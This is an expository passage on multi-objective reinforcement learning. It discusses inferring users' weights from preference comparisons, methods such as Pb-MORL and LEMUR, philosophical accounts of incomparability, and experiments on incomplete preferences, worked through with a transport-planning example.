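The choice of policy can depend on the assumption that each policy's scores are certain. Suppose C scores 8 points for time saved in half its runs and 0 in the other half, and always scores 7 for landscape. Its value vector is still (4, 7), and the utility of its averages is still 47.04. But the runs have utilities of 47.08 and 7, which average 27.04, so C is now far worse than B on the ESR reading. A planner who cares about single runs can't choose from a list of value vectors, even if they know the utility function, because the list doesn't show how the results vary.

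### Where a single reward fails altogether

No reward, even one that depends on the whole history of a run, will suit a planner who goes by average scores. The planner ranks the mixture above both B and D, but under any reward the mixture's expected total can't be higher than both of theirs.

The same argument covers a user who wants the smaller of the two average scores to be as large as possible. The smaller score is 0 for both A and D, but an even mixture of them averages (5, 5). The user strictly prefers the mixture to either policy, a preference that no reward can represent. Skalse and Abate's claimed proof covers rewards of the usual kind, which depend only on the current step. These two examples don't rely on that restriction, but they do assume a user who judges policies by their averages and accepts random mixtures.

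The earlier argument about gambles and linear utility also applies here. A single reward can reproduce such a user's ranking only if some fixed weights produce the same ranking.

### What one choice reveals

So far, the planner has announced a weight or a utility function. If the planner can't do this, the system might try to infer the weights from their choices. Each comparison between two policies divides the possible weights at the point where the two policies have equal utility.

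| Choice between | The first is better if w is above |
|---|---|
| B and C | 1/4 (0.25) |
| B and D | 4/11 (0.36) |
| C and D | 3/7 (0.43) |
| A and D | 1/2 (0.50) |
| A and C | 7/13 (0.54) |
| A and B | 2/3 (0.67) |

If the planner picks B from all five policies, w lies between 4/11 and 2/3, so a point of landscape is worth between 0.5 and 1.75 points of time. This range is too wide to tell whether the planner would take A over D. If they say they would, w is at least 1/2. If they then prefer C to A, w is at most 7/13. Together, the three answers narrow w to an interval about 0.04 wide, in which a point of landscape is worth between 0.86 and 1 point of time.

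Now suppose that the planner picks C, a choice that no linear weights fit. Roijers and colleagues conclude that their mine owner, who makes the same kind of choice, must be using a nonlinear function, perhaps without knowing it. The choice alone implies only that the owner doesn't have fixed weights. The claim that some other function produced the choice depends on the premise that there is always a function.

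We can in fact write down a suitable function for any choice from the Pareto front. For C, at (4, 7), one such function is

min(V₁ − 4, V₂ − 7) + 0.01(V₁ + V₂).

This utility function is strictly increasing. It gives C a utility of 0.11 and every other policy less than 0, because each of the others falls short of C on at least one objective. If we replace 4 and 7 with the scores of A, B or D, that policy has the highest utility instead. So whichever undominated policy the planner picks, some strictly increasing utility function will make the choice look optimal, and we cannot tell from a single choice whether the planner had a utility function at all.

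Several choices together can rule out every weight. If the planner prefers A to D, w must be at least 1/2. If they also prefer D to C, w must be at most 3/7. No weight satisfies both conditions, so this planner has no fixed exchange rate between the objectives. A nonlinear utility function could still rank the policies A, D, C. But if the planner also prefers C to A, the three preferences form a cycle, and no utility function, linear or nonlinear, fits them. Choosing E over B would instead be evidence against the assumption that more is better.

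### Noisy answers

Real people make slips, so most methods that learn from comparisons don't treat an answer as a hard limit on the weights. They use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952, which makes a preference more likely the larger the difference in utility. For B and D, it says

P(B preferred to D) = 1/(1 + exp(−(U_B − U_D))).

At w = 0.5, B has a utility of 6.5 and D has 5, so the planner should pick B 82% of the time. At w = 0.3, B has 6.3 and D has 7, so the planner should pick B 33% of the time. The system searches for the weights, or the rewards, that make the recorded answers most probable.

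This model handles slips well, but it also hides the evidence that the planner has no weights. For the planner who prefers A to D and D to C, the fitted weight is about 0.56. At that weight, the first answer has a probability of 75% and the second 29%, so the second is treated as a probable slip. The best policy at that weight is B. A system built this way would therefore recommend B and support it with a precise-looking weight, although no weight is consistent with both of the planner's answers.

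One remedy is to repeat the question. Most slips should disappear the second time, so a planner who keeps preferring D to C gives the system evidence about the model. Another is to allow a third answer, such as "I can't compare them", though what the system should learn from that answer is a separate problem.

### Inferring weights from rewards and from choices

Yang and colleagues made an early attempt to recover hidden weights in the 2019 paper that introduced envelope Q-learning. They first trained their network to act well for any weights, then gave it a new task with hidden weights. After acting, the system received only a single number, the weighted reward, rather than a user's choices. It drew trial weights from a bell-shaped distribution, ran the network with them, and shifted the centre of the distribution towards weights that earned more.

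In one test the rewards were six nutrients, and each task put all the weight on one of them. After 15 episodes, the system had placed between 75% and 96% of the weight on the right nutrient in every task. The results were weaker in a version of the video game Super Mario with five objectives and 100 episodes per task. The system gave the largest weight to the wrong objective in two of the five tasks. When only killing enemies counted, for instance, it gave enemies a weight of 0.23 and coins 0.39. Yang and colleagues describe both tests as showing good alignment, which fits the nutrient results but somewhat overstates the Mario results.

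Even without noise, this kind of search can't always identify the planner's hidden weight. If that weight is 0.5, trial weights of 0.4 and 0.6 both lead to B and earn exactly the same reward, so the search can't distinguish them from the true value. This does no harm while the available policies stay the same, but it matters if a new policy appears or if someone wants to use the inferred weight to describe what the planner values.

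Yang and colleagues also ran the procedure on the original game, with the ordinary game score as the reward. The procedure returned weights of 0.37 for moving forward and 0.23 for time, which they note resembles how people play. But it returns weights for any score, even one that isn't a weighted sum of the objectives.

Planners don't state their utilities as numbers. If they did, one number would be enough to find w, since a utility of 5 for A means that 10w = 5. Choices carry much less information, and later systems have had to work with that limit. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) mentions two systems that infer one user's weights when the reward for each objective is known. *Promptable Behaviors* uses demonstrations, comparisons of behaviour or instructions in ordinary language. The other, by Hu, Luo and Li, uses a decision maker's answers to steer the search towards the part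 of the front they prefer.

An algorithm can also use choices without estimating weights. In *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Zeng (2025) has the user pick a favourite from the current undominated policies in every round. The algorithm then searches only for policies that are strictly better than the favourite. Users can change their minds by going back to an older policy outside the current limits.

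In tests with an artificial utility function in place of a user, this method converged faster than a non-interactive one when the function strongly favoured one objective. Zeng warns that the search can get stuck in a local optimum, and the transport example suggests how. Suppose the system has found only A and E so far, and the planner's weight is 0.3. A has a utility of 3 and E has 5.1, so the planner picks E. Only B and C dominate E, so the search moves towards them and excludes D, which would be the planner's best policy with a utility of 7.

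### Learning the objectives when the weights are given

Two recent methods learn from preferences and produce policies for many weights, but neither discovers the user's weights, each for a different reason.

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem that designers often can't write down a reward even for a single objective. Their method, Pb-MORL, shows a "teacher" two short stretches of behaviour and a list of weights, and the teacher says which stretch is better under those weights. The system then uses the Bradley-Terry model to find a reward vector that explains the answers, and trains a network on that vector with envelope Q-learning. Because the weights are given in each question, the system learns how each stretch of behaviour scores on each objective, rather than what the weights are.

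Mu and colleagues acknowledge that people often find it difficult to rank every behaviour against every other, but their proofs assume that the teacher can compare any two stretches of behaviour under any weights, that these comparisons are transitive, and that a true reward exists whenever a teacher can express preferences. The teacher may also give the label 0.5, but that label covers both "equally good" and "I can't tell", so the two answers have the same effect on the reward.

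One of their theorems shows that the whole Pareto front can be recovered without asking the teacher to make any trade-offs. The teacher compares policies with all the weight on one objective, then with all the weight on the next. If one policy wins every time, it dominates the other. The recovered front includes policies like C that no mixed weights would select, and the teacher never has to say how much commuter time the landscape is worth.

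In the experiments, the teacher was a script that computed its answers from the true reward. Mu and colleagues compared Pb-MORL on five tasks with an "oracle", the same learning algorithm with direct access to that reward.

| Task | Expected utility against the oracle | Hypervolume against the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree with six nutrients | Equal | Higher |
| Gathering gold and gems | Close | Lower |
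| Managing energy storage | Higher | Equal |
| Driving on a three-lane highway | Higher | Higher |

On the fifth, a submarine searching for treasure, the expected utility was about the same. Mu and colleagues attribute the wins to preferences guiding learning more flexibly than raw rewards do. The script derived its preferences from the true reward, so they can't have contained information that the oracle lacked. The gain has to come from how the learned reward affects training, though with five runs per method some of it may be luck.

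A human teacher would face two obstacles that the script did not. First, each round of questions combines 300 pairs of behaviours with 10 lists of weights, so the teacher would have to give 3,000 answers. At ten seconds each, that would take more than eight hours. Second, and more basically, the teacher has to say which behaviour is better if, for example, safety has a weight of 0.7 and speed 0.3. Those weights mean something only if safety and speed have units, and the system is still learning the scales on which it will score them.

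### One reward for each person

LEMUR learns from several teachers who disagree. Adikari and colleagues assume that each teacher has a hidden linear utility function over the same basic rewards, and their system learns a separate reward model for each teacher from that teacher's comparisons. It then treats the teachers' utilities as the objectives and trains six policies, each weighting the teachers differently. Each person involved can pick the policy that suits them.

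Suppose two members of the planning committee put weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on commuter time. A gives the first member a utility of 8 and the second 2, B gives them 6.8 and 6.2, and D gives them 2 and 8. Weighting the two members equally is the same as using w = 0.5, so B wins. A weighted sum of linear utilities is itself linear, so LEMUR's second level of weights leads back to the problem this section began with. Somebody has to decide how much each member counts, and Adikari and colleagues state that their system never learns these weights from feedback.

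The choice of units matters at this level too. In the Bradley-Terry model, doubling all of a person's utilities makes their predicted answers more certain. Someone who answers decisively will therefore tend to get a learned reward with a larger range than someone who hesitates. Unless the system rescales the rewards, weighting both people equally gives the decisive one more influence.

The main version of LEMUR doesn't learn each teacher's weights either. It takes them as an input and asks each question under weights that vary slightly around them. Adikari and colleagues also tested a version that never receives the teachers' weights and learns one ordinary reward per teacher. They report that it still found good compromises, and this result is more relevant to real users than the main version's.

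The main experiments used two scripted teachers on four simulated tasks. In one task, a robot had to run, and one teacher wanted it to be fast while the other wanted it to save energy. LEMUR came closest to a version trained on the true utilities. Two simpler methods, which pooled all the answers into one reward or averaged the learned rewards, made almost no progress. The scoring explains part of that gap, because it credits each teacher with the best result from any policy in the set, and LEMUR had six policies while the simpler methods had one.

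The comparison with Pb-MORL is fairer, because both methods had six policies. LEMUR had a clearly higher hypervolume on a simulated hopping robot, at 3.67 million against 2.27 million. On the other three tasks the differences were within one standard deviation, and Pb-MORL had the higher average on two of them. LEMUR used 3,900 answers per teacher by default, but 260 were enough for adequate policies on the running robot, and performance held up reasonably well when 15% of the answers were wrong.

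Adikari and colleagues also tried the method with human teachers. Two of the researchers watched pairs of short videos of the running robot and gave 200 answers each in less than half an hour, which shows that people can supply enough answers for the method to work. The resulting policies differed visibly, with long bounding strides for one teacher and a low, crouched gait for the other, and LEMUR found a policy in between. But each teacher had written instructions to prefer either fast running or calm, low-effort movement, so the method recovered preferences that the teachers had been assigned.

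## What if the user has no weights to reveal?

Methods that infer weights from choices need the user to have preferences. But a planner might compare B, at (7, 6), with D, at (0, 10), and prefer neither. A planner with a weight of exactly 4/11 would react this way, because B and D then have equal utility, but so might a planner who has no weight. Slightly changing one of the policies can help tell these two planners apart.

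### The small-improvement test

Suppose the system finds B+, a slightly better version of B that scores (7.2, 6.2). The planner prefers B+ to B because it is better on both objectives. If B and D are equally good, anything better than B is also better than D, so the planner should choose B+ over D. At a weight of 4/11, for example, B+ has a utility of 6.56 and D has 6.36. If the planner thinks it over and still has no preference between B+ and D, then B and D were not equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test.

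If having no preference between two options means that they have the same utility, then no strictly increasing utility function, linear or nonlinear, fits the planner's answers. Such a function u would need u(B) = u(D) and u(B+) = u(D), so u(B+) = u(B). But B+ is better on both objectives, so u(B+) must be higher than u(B). The planner whose preferences ran in a circle from A to D to C and back to A didn't fit any utility function either. Most people would call that circle a mistake, but it is much harder to say what mistake this planner has made.

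In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) applies the test to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. If he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought, he would still be torn. Wang also gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which costs less, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Wang calls such options "incommensurable" and stresses that the word describes a relation between options, not objectives. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but a shopper may still be indifferent between two baskets that each contain both.

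The test can fail when people overlook small differences. Suppose the planner does have a weight of 4/11 but can't notice a difference in utility of less than 0.5. B+ is ahead of D by only 0.2, so the planner reports no preference, even though a utility function accurately describes what they care about. Economists sometimes say such a person has "thick" indifference curves.

### Ignorance, vagueness, parity and incomparability

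Philosophers have offered several explanations for a planner who fails the test even when the difference is easy to notice.

| Account | What it claims about B and D | Is there a hidden weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | One is better or they are equal, but the planner can't tell which | Yes |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | Many weights are acceptable, and none is determinately the right one |
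| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | No |
| Incomparability | Neither is better and they are not equal, because no comparison holds | No |

According to epistemicism, the planner doesn't know their own ranking. Suppose their weight is really 0.33. D has a utility of 6.7, B has 6.33 and B+ has 6.53, so D is better than both. But if the planner can't distinguish a weight of 0.33 from one of 0.4, at which B is better than D, they will have no opinion about how D compares with B or B+. This account is the most favourable to coverage sets, since the planner still has a best policy and a CCS still contains it. But its defenders have to explain what makes 0.33 the correct weight, rather than 0.34, if no amount of information or reflection would reveal it. Wang describes epistemicism as a minority position and rejects it without giving an argument.

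John Broome argues that the problem is vagueness. If we improve a poor version of B little by little, the first versions are clearly worse than D and the last are clearly better, but for some in between, it is indeterminate which is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Under supervaluationism, one theory of vagueness, a statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. For the planner, each way of making "better" precise could be a weight. "B is better than D" is true at some acceptable weights and false at others, so it is neither true nor false. "B is better, or D is better, or they are equal" is true at every weight, so it is true. Wang notes that whether incomparability is a kind of vagueness depends partly on what vagueness is. If vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know, Broome's account becomes a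 form of epistemicism.

Joseph Raz would reject the claim that either B is better, D is better, or they are equal. He held that some options are not comparable in value, and he treated the small-improvement pattern as the mark of such cases.

Ruth Chang agrees that none of the three usual relations holds but denies that this makes the options incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation, parity. Her argument, adapted to the planner, starts with a policy that saves no time and preserves 1 point of landscape. B is clearly better than this policy. We then raise the policy's landscape score in tiny steps until it reaches 10 and the policy becomes D. If a tiny improvement on one objective can never turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, B and D must be comparable. The small-improvement test shows that neither is better and that they are not equal, so some other relation must hold between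 them. A critic can reply that arguments in tiny steps are unreliable, because removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

The planner's answers can't settle this dispute, because all the accounts are consistent with the same answers. The accounts differ on whether a coverage set contains the planner's best policy. Epistemicism implies that it does if the planner's hidden utility function is in the class that the set covers. If Raz or Chang is right, there may be no single best policy.

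### A range of exchange rates

Economists have a formal model of incomplete preferences that is compatible with most of these accounts. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped completeness from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and kept the others. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, quote his view that completeness is "inaccurate as a description of real life" and hard to accept even as an ideal. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a set of utility functions, U, can represent such preferences exactly:

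x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

If U contains a single function, the person's preferences are complete. If it contains several and they disagree about which of two options is better, the person neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between the two.

If a planner judges policies by their average scores and satisfies independence and continuity, the functions in U are linear, so the planner has a set of weights. Suppose the set contains every weight w from 0.3 to 0.5. Each policy's utility is a straight line in w, so it is enough to compare policies at w = 0.3 and w = 0.5.

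| Policy | Utility at w = 0.3 | Utility at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A (10, 0) | 3 | 5 |
| B (7, 6) | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| B+ (7.2, 6.2) | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| C (4, 7) | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| D (0, 10) | 7 | 5 |
| E (3, 6) | 5.1 | 4.5 |

B and D are unranked because D is ahead at 0.3 and B is ahead at 0.5. The same is true of B+ and D, so the model reproduces the result of the small-improvement test. The planner can still rank seven of the ten pairs among the original five policies. For example, B beats A, C and E at both ends. The three unranked pairs are B and D, C and D, and A and E.

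In terms of exchange rates, this planner will give up as much as 1 point of commuter time for a point of landscape, refuses to give up more than 2.33, and has no settled view about rates in between. Choosing D over B gives up 1.75 points of time per point of landscape, and choosing D over B+ gives up 1.89, so both trades fall in the unsettled range. B would have to improve by 0.7 on both objectives before the planner ranked it at least as high as D at every weight.

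Under this model, comparing policies that are close together could distinguish a range of weights from thick indifference curves. Take a policy at (6.3, 6.4), a tenth of the way from B to D. If the planner has a range of weights, B needs only a tenth of the earlier improvement, 0.07 on each objective, to rank at least as high as this policy. If the planner has a weight of 4/11 and overlooks differences below 0.5, B still needs an improvement of 0.5. Incomparability that comes from a range of weights should therefore be most noticeable between options that are far apart.

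One objection is that the model replaces one implausibly exact number with two. A planner who can't name a weight is unlikely to know that their range ends at 0.3, so that an improvement of 0.69 leaves them undecided and one of 0.71 doesn't. The endpoints are best treated as rough limits on the trades the planner would clearly accept or refuse.

### Committees that rank by unanimity

A group can have the same kind of incomplete ranking even if every member knows their exact weight. The three committee members with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 might agree to rank one policy above another only if nobody objects. The first two members prefer B to D, but the third prefers D, so the committee ranks neither above the other. If B+ replaces B, the third member still prefers D, with a utility of 8 against 6.4 for B+. The committee still ranks neither policy higher, so it fails the small-improvement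 test.

Utility is linear in w, so if the members with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 rank two policies the same way, everyone with a weight in between does too. The committee's unanimous ranking is therefore the same as that of a single planner with a range of weights from 0.2 to 0.8. This range is so wide that the members all agree only on the two pairs that dominance already ranks, B over E and C over E.

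The philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz use this similarity to describe a single person's mind. In the passage Wang quotes, they compare an ambivalent person to someone with a group of conflicting jurors in their head, each with one of the permissible rankings. On their account, two options are incomparable if it is permissible to prefer the first and also permissible to prefer the second.

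### Levi's and Sen's rules

When preferences are incomplete, there may be no best option, meaning one at least as good as all the others. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the economist Amartya Sen proposed different rules for choosing in such cases. Levi's rule allows an option if it is best according to at least one permissible utility function. Sen's rule allows an option if no other available option is better. Both rules give the usual answer when preferences over the five policies are complete, but they can differ for a planner with a range of weights.

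| Permissible weights on commuter time | Levi: best at some permissible weight | Sen: no other policy is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 only | D | D |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | B, D | B, D |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | B, D | B, C, D |
| 0 to 1 | A, B, D | A, B, C, D |

With weights from 0.2 to 0.5, C beats B at the low end and D at the high end, so neither B nor D is better than C at every weight. Sen's rule therefore admits C. Levi's rule excludes it because some policy is better than C at each weight, though not always the same one. A supporter of Sen's rule can ask which policy the planner should have chosen instead of C, and there is no single answer under Levi's rule. If the planner accepts random mixtures, the answer is the mixture of B and D that averages (4, 7.71). It beats C, so both rules then exclude C.

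The last row matches the two kinds of coverage set. If every linear weight is permissible, Levi's rule selects the planner's CCS and Sen's rule selects the PCS. If every strictly increasing utility function is permissible, both rules select the PCS, because each policy on the Pareto front is best for some such function.

These sets therefore have a second interpretation, in which the user has no hidden utility function. On the usual interpretation, the planner has a weight that the system doesn't know, and {A, B, D} contains the policy that is best at that weight. On the alternative, the planner's values leave every weight open, and {A, B, D} contains the policies that those values permit. The algorithm and its output stay the same. But the system can no longer promise that one of these policies is the planner's best, and finding out more about the planner may not narrow the set. (Neither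 rule picks a single policy from the ones it admits.)

The match is imperfect because a CCS can leave out permissible policies. For example, it can omit the policy at (3.5, 8), halfway between B and D, which ties with them at w = 4/11. A planner with a hidden weight loses no utility from this omission. But for a planner with a range of weights from 0.3 to 0.5, the halfway policy is admissible under both rules, and it isn't equal to B or D. It is also the only one of the three that avoids an extreme on both objectives, which an undecided planner might value. A system for users without weights should therefore return the whole undominated set, or at least one policy for each value vector in it. A PCS already does this for the Pareto front.

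A similar problem can arise with groups. If the committee consisted only of the members with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their favourites would be A and D. B, the obvious compromise, would give them utilities of 6.8 and 6.2 but would be neither member's favourite. Levi's rule admits B only if intermediate weights are also permissible, and Levi did allow such compromises between values.

### The Identification Problem

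Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognize when options are incomparable, and calls this the Identification Problem. The argument covers the two main ways of optimizing for several objectives. An agent that uses one utility function treats every pair of options as ranked or equal, so it never finds a pair incomparable. An agent that computes a Pareto front returns all the undominated options, which may include incomparable pairs, equally good pairs, and pairs in which one option is clearly preferable. Wang's example of a clear preference is preventing the Holocaust over having a piece of cake. The cake is better on one objective, so neither option dominates the other, but nobody would find the choice hard.

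This limit comes up in allocating donated livers. Sharing organs over longer distances gives the sickest patients better access, but it increases transport time and the risk of damage to the organ. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies on historical US data, plotted those that no other policy dominated, and left policymakers to choose among them. The plot doesn't show whether policymakers would find two of these policies equally good, prefer one, or be unable to compare them.

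We can test Wang's argument on three planners who differ in their weights.

| Planner | B or D? | B+ or D? |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 | B | B+ |
| w = 4/11 | Equally good | B+ |
| Every w from 0.3 to 0.5 is permissible | No preference | No preference |

A Pareto method returns {A, B, C, D} for all three planners, so Wang is right that it can't tell them apart. Its only inputs are the value vectors, which are the same for every planner, so no method could identify a planner's preferences from them. A system could distinguish these three planners by asking the two questions in the table after computing the front.

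Wang goes further and claims that no later step in a multi-objective method can make the distinction, because optimization itself conflicts with incomparability. This claim is too strong, since a system that has stored the value vectors can check with a few multiplications whether B beats D at both 0.3 and 0.5. Wang's proposed solution works similarly. An agent would contain several reward models with slightly different weights. It would prefer one option to another only if every model ranked it higher, and would treat the choice as hard if the models' rankings differed. Each of these models is an ordinary optimizer, so the Identification Problem applies to agents with a single utility function or none, not to optimizers in general. Wang accepts that the problem may be solvable, and presents the proposal as a concept without testing its technical feasibility.

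Somebody still has to supply the permissible weights, and the proposal can't determine why they differ. An engineer who believed that the planner had a hidden weight between 0.3 and 0.5 could build exactly the same agent. Wang distinguishes the proposal from robust optimization, a family of methods for coping with uncertain quantities, partly on the grounds that those methods use continuous ranges of weights, whereas the proposal uses a set of separate ones. For linear utilities and two objectives, this difference doesn't affect the ranking, since the models at 0.3 and 0.5 agree exactly when all the models in that range agree. That leaves Wang's other distinction, that robust optimization assumes there is a correct weight and the proposal assumes there isn't.

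Wang gives several reasons to care whether an agent can identify hard choices. Even experts who agree completely about values may agree that no exact set of weights is correct, so an agent with exact weights would misrepresent them. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had decided without difficulty. The reason most relevant to inferring weights is that an agent can't tell from a choice alone how the person made it. Someone who picks Lisbon may have preferred it from the start, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference while thinking it over.

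### Letting the user answer "incomparable"

One way to improve the data is to let people report that they can't compare two options. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, develop a theory of learning from such reports. An expert compares two stretches of behaviour and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Drago and colleagues note that existing systems commonly discard comparisons the expert can't decide, but argue that these are informative because they show where the objectives conflict.

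Their model extends the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the expert has a hidden utility for each objective. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the amounts by which the first option is ahead of the second on each. Every answer receives a score:

- First is better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- Second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- Equivalent: α
- Incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The numbers α and β measure how readily the expert reports equivalence and incomparability, and γ measures how strongly the expert reacts to conflict between the objectives.

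Suppose the planner's utilities are the scores in the transport example, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.3. For B and D, the differences are 7 and −4, and the model predicts that the planner will answer "incomparable" 62% of the time and prefer B 27% of the time. Replacing B with B+ lowers the rate of "incomparable" answers only to 59%, so the model also reproduces the small-improvement pattern. For B and E, where B dominates, the model predicts that the planner will prefer B 64% of the time and answer "incomparable" 20% of the time.

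Learning such a model is harder than learning an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Drago and colleagues set requirements for the answers in extreme cases. For example, an option that is far better on every objective should usually win, and a large conflict between objectives should usually produce "incomparable". They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets these requirements has a convex loss function, which would rule out local minima where a search for the best fit could get stuck.

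The model drops the assumption of one hidden utility but still assumes one for each objective. It also adds these utilities to calculate how likely a clear preference is, so it still contains an exchange rate between them. With γ = 0.1, the most likely answer to a comparison of B and D would be that B is better.

### Do people have incomplete preferences?

Whether some users have no weights is partly an empirical question, but observing ordinary choices can't settle it, because a person who has to choose will pick something with or without weights. Experimenters have therefore looked for patterns that complete preferences can't easily explain.

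*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) discusses psychologists' finding that people express systematically different preferences depending on how they are asked. In the choice procedure, a person picks between two options. In the matching procedure, the experimenter leaves out one score and asks which value would make the options equally good. For example, the planner might be asked how much landscape a policy that saves no time would have to preserve to be as good as B. An answer of 9 implies that D, with 10, is better than B, but the same planner might choose B over D when asked directly. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed ranking that people simply look up, though they could also have a ranking that one of the procedures distorts.

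Cettolin and Riedl designed an experiment that closely resembles a small-improvement test. Their 55 participants, mostly students at Maastricht University, could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Urn B always contained 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Urn A had a known chance of winning, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points across 21 decisions. For each decision, participants could pick an urn or state that they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose for them.

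Someone who is indifferent when urn A offers a 40% chance should prefer urn A at 45%. Under most standard theories with complete preferences, people will therefore choose the indifference option at most once. Cettolin and Riedl excluded participants who had made plainly inferior choices in the first or last decision, which left 35. Of these, 48% chose the option at least twice, usually in consecutive decisions. This fits a person who considers a range of probabilities for urn B. If the range is 33% to 47%, for example, that person can't rank the urns when urn A offers 35%, 40% or 45%.

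Two further experiments tested other explanations. One replaced urn B with a certain €7.50. If people simply overlooked small differences, they should still have chosen the indifference option repeatedly, but 90% chose it at most once. The other raised the prize for urn B to €20. As the theory predicted, participants now tended to choose indifference at higher chances of winning with urn A, and about 60% chose it at least twice. Each analysis had only about 40 participants.

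People may also choose the random device because they like to randomize. Someone with complete preferences who dislikes unknown odds, for example, might use it to hedge between the urns. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate the two explanations. According to Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, it measured how much participants would pay to randomize, on the assumption that people who value randomizing will pay something for it. Roughly half of the participants made choices that didn't fit the standard theories. Of these, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomize, and the rest fitted both explanations. So only about a quarter of all participants gave clear evidence of incomplete preferences.

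Halevy and colleagues tried to rule out a wider range of complete preferences. Participants bet on which of two shapes was larger and could choose to randomize between the bets. They also stated what chance of winning a lottery would be worth as much as each bet, either as a single number or as a range. Many choices fitted the simplest standard theory, but those that didn't were often inconsistent even with a very general class of complete preferences that allows for hedging. Everyone wanted to bet on the larger shape, so they were unsure about a fact, whereas the planner may know every relevant fact and still be undecided about what matters more.

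*Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, by Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), is closer to the planner's situation. Each gamble in their online experiment paid one amount if a dictionary's word of the day on a future date was a verb and another amount if it wasn't. A gamble was a pair of numbers, like a value vector, and the probability of a verb corresponded to the weight. The 639 people in the main sample compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. They could rank one above the other, rank them "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. An algorithm estimated their preferences from their answers, and its predictions determined what some of them were paid. It ignored every "don't know", so people had a reason to give that answer only when a forced ranking would have made its estimates less accurate.

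Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but these answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons. Participants who gave the answer did so an average of 3.3 times in 50 comparisons. Uncertainty about the word of the day doesn't seem to be the main reason. Among people who said they were certain of its probability, 36% still gave a "don't know", and when the experimenters stated the probability of winning, 37% did. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mostly unsure of their own tastes, in this case how much risk they wanted to take.

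Participants also seemed to distinguish "don't know" from "the same". When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% answered "the same" and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". This is relevant to Wang's doubt that ordinary people could use an "incommensurable" option reliably, because it shows that they can recognize equality. But "I don't know how I rank them" could still mean either that they don't know their ranking or that they don't have one.

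Nielsen and Rigotti also report a much higher figure, with up to 98% of participants having incomplete preferences. Everyone compared the gambles twice, in random order, once with all the answers available and once with only a choice between the two gambles. The higher figure includes everyone who ranked one gamble above another when all the answers were available but picked the other when they had to choose. People reversed 14% of the strict preferences they stated when they were free not to, and each person stated about 45 of these on average. If every answer had an independent 14% chance of reversing by accident, more than 99% of people would reverse at least once, so the 98% is what we would expect from careless mistakes alone. Better evidence of incomplete preferences is that the comparisons people reversed more often also tended to draw more "don't know" answers, with correlations of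 0.80 and 0.83. But people with complete preferences could also reverse more often and answer "don't know" more often when two gambles are almost equally good.

In another version of the experiment, with 200 new participants, the experimenters hid some of the payments and wrote others as long sums. Of these participants, 76% answered "don't know" at least once. This shows that people will give that answer when they can't work out what they are comparing, which is a different problem from being unable to weigh two things they understand.

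Halevy and colleagues object that Nielsen and Rigotti's payment scheme doesn't guarantee that honest answers are in a participant's interest, and that a participant who would rather randomize can't teach this to the algorithm. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that the scheme may not, in theory, reward honesty for everyone, but argue from several consistency checks that people answered truthfully.

Other evidence favours complete preferences. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 people chose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximizing a utility function, usually one with several ties. Nielsen and Rigotti themselves think that forcing people to choose in simple comparisons gives a fairly good picture of their tastes.

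A coverage set doesn't usually offer simple comparisons, however. In Nielsen and Rigotti's data, the gambles that people couldn't rank against a reference gamble were further from it, on average, than the gambles they ranked equal to it. The average distances were 9.2 and 6.0 for one reference gamble, and 6.3 and 4.7 for the other. We would expect this pattern if people had a range of weights, but not if they only failed to notice differences below a fixed size. B and D are neighbours in the planner's CCS, yet they differ by 7 points on one objective and 4 on the other. People may therefore lack a preference between policies in a coverage set more often than the 3% figure suggests, although nobody in these experiments had to choose between such policies.

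## Can a policy be chosen from the set without weights?

An agent can follow only one policy at a time, so even a user without weights needs some way to choose from the set. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that this step brings back the problem the set was supposed to avoid. Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, justice and mercy have no common measure, and accepts that a Pareto front can represent such values without putting them on one scale. But the system must then act, and Spizzirri sees only three ways to select a policy:

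- An implicit weighting, which means "smuggling commensuration back in".
- An arbitrary tie-break, which gives up the claim that the choice reflects anyone's values.
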